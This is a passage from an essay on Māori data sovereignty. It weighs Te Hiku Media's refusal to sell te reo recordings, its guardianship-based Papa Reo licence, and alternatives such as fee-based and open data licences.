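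Speakers could refuse Lionbridge's offer, and it paid far more than the gift card in Atlanta, so "theft" is an odd word for it. Te Hiku objected to what would happen afterwards, when an outside company would own the software and charge Māori to use it. From 1867, New Zealand's government required schools to teach Māori children in English, and some teachers beat pupils who spoke te reo. Later, as families moved to the cities, the share of Māori who spoke it fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Keoni Mahelona, Te Hiku's chief technology officer and a native Hawaiian, said of a similar plan by the language app Duolingo, "It's just like taking our land and selling it back to us."

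Lionbridge needed only a few people to accept. If Komene's 4,000 phrases were of average length for the competition, they came to about six hours, so 50 people recording as much as she did could have matched the whole collection. If Lionbridge paid $45 for each recorded hour, that would have cost about $14,000. According to the ITU, more than 50,000 people speak te reo well or very well, so one in a thousand would have been enough. As with the brothers whose data revealed each other, a few willing sellers can make everyone else's refusal almost ineffective.

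### Guardianship and ownership

Te Hiku says it does not own the recordings. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) contrasts ownership with kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. An owner may generally sell or destroy a thing, but a guardian, or kaitiaki, cares for it because of ties to ancestors and descendants, so the living generation has no right to sell it. A kaitiaki is roughly equivalent to a trustee in English law, although a trustee may often sell what she holds if the beneficiaries gain.

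The idea has some support in New Zealand. The Treaty of Waitangi, signed in 1840, upholds Māori authority over their taonga, or treasures, and Kukutai (2024) notes in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that the law recognises the Māori language as a taonga. Some Māori apply the word to data too. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that the technologist Amber Craig, speaking at a technology summit in November 2026, described information as a living taonga that people should steward and not own.

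Guardianship does not rule out paying people. Te Taka Keegan, a professor at the University of Waikato, and his student Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice in their local dialect from under eight hours of recordings by one woman, Ngaringi Katipa. She agreed to the work and they paid her. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell her real voice from the copy, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Keegan says that under ordinary intellectual property rules the voice is Katipa's, but that in Māori terms it belongs to the collective and her role is to protect it for her descendants. He has not released it publicly, and in 2026 he was discussing with her three iwi how they could become its guardians.

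Unlike most objections to selling kidneys or babies, Te Hiku's refusal is not about the price itself. It is closer to Satz's point that people who sell their votes trade something they do not fully own. It also fits Healey's account of consent, under which Katipa can release a company from its duties to her but not from any duties it may have to her iwi.

People often sell work that depends on a shared language. An English novelist does not ask other English speakers for permission to sell a book, and Māori teachers and translators charge for their work. If te reo belongs to the people as a whole, it is unclear why a teacher may sell lessons when a speaker may not sell recordings.

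The best answer is that a company whose voice assistant reached most learners would have a great deal of power over how children learn to speak, which a teacher does not gain by charging a fee. In te reo, *keke* means cake, *kēkē* means armpit and *kekē* means to creak, so software that got the vowel lengths wrong would teach people the wrong words. Even accurate software might spread one standard form at the expense of the dialects, which Keegan values because they tie the language to a place. No company could have this much influence over English, because it has too many speakers and too many rival products. The argument is therefore much stronger for a small language, particularly one that a government tried to suppress, than for languages in general.

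### How the licence works

Te Hiku does not release its recordings openly. Outside developers can instead apply to use Papa Reo's API, which lets their software send in audio and receive a transcript without needing a copy of the recordings or the model.

Developers must sign a binding agreement before they get access. Kukutai reports that it forbids them to use the API for surveillance or tracking, to mine Māori data, or to build Māori corpora, the collections of speech or text from which language software learns. It also forbids anything inconsistent with the principles of Māori data sovereignty, meaning Māori control over Māori data. Under Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, whoever submits audio remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Any benefit from Te Hiku's own data must go back to the people the data came from.

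The ban on anything inconsistent with Māori data sovereignty is vague, and a company's lawyers might refuse to agree to it. Vague terms worked against the actor in Adam Coy's avatar contract, but here they work against the buyer, because a company that is unsure whether Te Hiku would approve of a new use has to ask.

In April 2022 only Te Hiku had used its data licence, and some people doubted that anyone could enforce it. By October 2023 Te Hiku was receiving more requests about the licence than its small team could answer, and it was giving priority to Indigenous communities and their supporters, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*.

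### The CARE principles and a licence with a fee

Te Hiku's approach has a counterpart in the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019. Many scientists already followed the FAIR principles, which hold that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (usable across different systems) and reusable. The alliance thought these left out who had the power to decide on reuse and who gained from it. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics:

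- Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- Authority to control means that they should govern it, including data that others hold.
- Responsibility requires those who work with the data to show how their work supports the people it describes, for instance by building skills and resources in their language.
- Ethics puts those people's rights and wellbeing first throughout the life of the data, including in uses that come later.

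These are principles for researchers and institutions to adopt, and they have no legal force. They also leave open whether a people should sell its recordings, so a community that voted to license them for a good price could satisfy all four.

The Esethu ("ours") licence, which the South African company Lelapa AI and its collaborators introduced in 2025, takes roughly that approach. They first applied it to a set of isiXhosa recordings, a language with about eight million native speakers. African organisations can use the recordings for free, while companies from elsewhere pay for commercial use, and the money funds further African language data.

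A fee is easier for a buyer to understand than a test of values, and it brings in money without a government grant. But once a company has paid for and downloaded the recordings, their makers have much less control over them than Te Hiku keeps by holding recordings on its own computers. It could also be hard to classify a company as African or foreign when, for example, American investors own most of a start-up in Cape Town.

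### Who speaks for the language

Te Hiku has a better claim to act for other people than Reddit does. At a meeting in May 2013, elders and other native speakers passed the resolutions that set its digital direction, and local tribes gave permission before it put the archive online. Its trustees represent the five iwi.

That mandate covers the far north, but the competition invited Māori groups from all over the country. New Zealand has roughly 900,000 Māori, and the 2,500 volunteers are fewer than one in 300 of them. Keegan would rather each iwi owned a language model trained on its members' speech, so that nobody would have to speak for all Māori. Each model would then have less data and less money.

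The Māori technology scholar Karaitiana Taiuru disputes the basis of the claim. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, he argues that no person or iwi owns the language, and neither do Māori as a whole. It is an official language of New Zealand, taxpayers fund its revival, and campaigners have long wanted everyone to use it. He praises Te Hiku's work but says the organisation has a conflict of interest, since it was competing with Lionbridge for the right to digitise te reo.

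Te Hiku does have a conflict of interest, because an organisation that guards a resource gains grants and standing by doing so, even if it is a charity. But Taiuru's other premise supports less than he claims, since a language can be open for everyone to speak without its recordings being open for any company to use. Taiuru himself is wary of recording. He retells a story in which the hero Māui traps his aunt's voice in a gourd and uses it to call the wind, and he warns that people cannot get a recorded voice back.

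Te Hiku's volunteers kept the rights to their own audio, so they can still sell it, and nothing would have stopped Komene from recording another 4,000 phrases for Lionbridge. Kukutai points out that New Zealand's Privacy Act recognises no collective privacy rights and that the country has no law on Māori data sovereignty. The group therefore has to persuade its members not to sell.

A law banning every speaker from selling recordings would be harder to defend. Kaitaia is a poor town, and a ban would cost some residents income because of a collective decision they might have opposed. Māori have no single body in which to vote on Lionbridge, whereas an actor can vote against a union contract she dislikes. A community that objects to such sales could instead pay its speakers, as Keegan did. Te Hiku's prize came to $2 per volunteer, and a fraction of its later grant would have matched Lionbridge's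 offer.

### Whether refusal keeps a language out of common tools

If communities refuse to supply data, their languages may be missing from the phones and assistants their children use. Jones, Te Hiku's chief executive, accepts that te reo will not be on every phone unless Te Hiku eventually works with large technology companies. The licence sets his terms for doing so.

Cooperation has not always helped either. In 2017 Google joined a campaign that collected more than 67,000 place names, which were supposed to lead to an app for pronouncing them. Google eventually told its partners that its voice software could not recognise te reo, according to Waatea News (2022). In RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024), Jones was still complaining about how global tools pronounced Māori.

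By 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity could all answer questions fluently in standard written te reo, because their makers had scraped text and audio by Māori communities and academics without permission. Companies also sell speech tools for te reo. *Language Accessibility Drives Speech Recognition Innovation From Isentia*, a company press release on Scoop, announces speech recognition and live translation from a media monitoring firm. Te Hiku's refusal secured a separate set of tools that Māori run themselves. It did not leave te reo out of widely used tools, but it did not give Māori control over those tools.

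Recordings that are already public are almost impossible to protect. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained partly on 1,381 hours of audio labelled as Māori, over four times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded. Software had assigned the labels, and OpenAI's researchers found that most of the audio in one set labelled Welsh was English, so the true amount of Māori audio may be much lower. Te Hiku condemned the project, asking who had given the company the right to use Indigenous speech.

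A licence binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't stop other companies from scraping a broadcast. Copyright gives Te Hiku some protection for its recordings, but if other courts follow Judge Alsup, American companies will often be free to train on copies they obtained lawfully. Copyright has never covered the sounds or grammar of a language. Te Hiku therefore has the most control over the competition recordings, which it never published, and the least over what Māori radio stations have broadcast or streamed for years. Taiuru told Te Ao Māori News (2025) that corporations already had the language.

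### The case for open recordings

Mozilla's Common Voice project, which began in 2017, collects speech in much the same way as Te Hiku's competition. Volunteers read sentences aloud, and Mozilla has traditionally released the recordings for anyone to use for any purpose, without paying or asking permission.

Openness has large advantages for small languages. A student can build a speech recogniser without negotiating with anybody, and no guardian can favour its own projects or turn down a good one. Te Hiku itself benefited, since its first model started from Mozilla's. Sharing also helps languages related to te reo. A researcher from the Cook Islands reached about 70% accuracy in one such language with only tens of hours of recordings by building on Te Hiku's data.

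Te Hiku's main reply is that open data most helps those who already have engineers and computers. A company can turn a free Māori data set into a product within weeks, while most Māori communities can do little with it. This argument is persuasive for data but less so for software. Te Hiku could not have obtained Mozilla's software if Mozilla had kept it for English speakers. A consistent position would be to share tools freely and restrict the recordings, but Te Hiku restricts its tools as well, though it gives other Indigenous groups priority.

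Refusal can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Te Hiku warns in its article that communities afraid of exploitation may keep knowledge even from their own members, which stops them from passing it on. Te Hiku avoided this because it had the skills to build something with its archive. Where a community has no engineers and its last fluent speakers are in their eighties, an open collection may be the only way to get software made while those speakers can still help.

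Mozilla has moved some way towards Te Hiku's view. Kathleen Siminyu, who worked on Common Voice, wanted people who contribute to a data set to have a say in its use, and in 2021 Mozilla began exploring a more protective licence. In 2025 it launched the Mozilla Data Collective, a platform where groups that supply data can set their own terms. A community can still choose to make its data fully open, which seems better than Mozilla making that choice for everyone.

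### Groups without a radio station

Photographers could not easily copy Te Hiku's refusal. They have no common ancestors or elders, and a photographer's right to sell a picture of solar panels does not come from other photographers. They may still gain from refusing together, but only by raising the price, which a union or collecting society can do without claiming that the pictures belong to everyone. Their refusal would also be weaker, because a developer can usually find other pictures, while good recordings of native te reo speakers are scarce.

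Forum users are a closer match. An answer about a noisy boiler often builds on several earlier ones, so no single writer has much claim to the whole discussion. A subreddit also has rules and moderators, and its members could vote on whether to sell. But Reddit holds the archive and has already licensed it. Iwi also know who their members are by descent, while many forums deliberately don't ask users who they are, so a company could create a thousand accounts just before the vote.

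A forum that ran its own server could solve part of this problem. It could limit votes to people who had posted for a year, keep its archive behind a login, and let developers query it under terms like Papa Reo's. Members would have to trust whoever ran the server, and that trust may take years to build. Te Hiku had been on air for 28 years before it asked people to record sentences.
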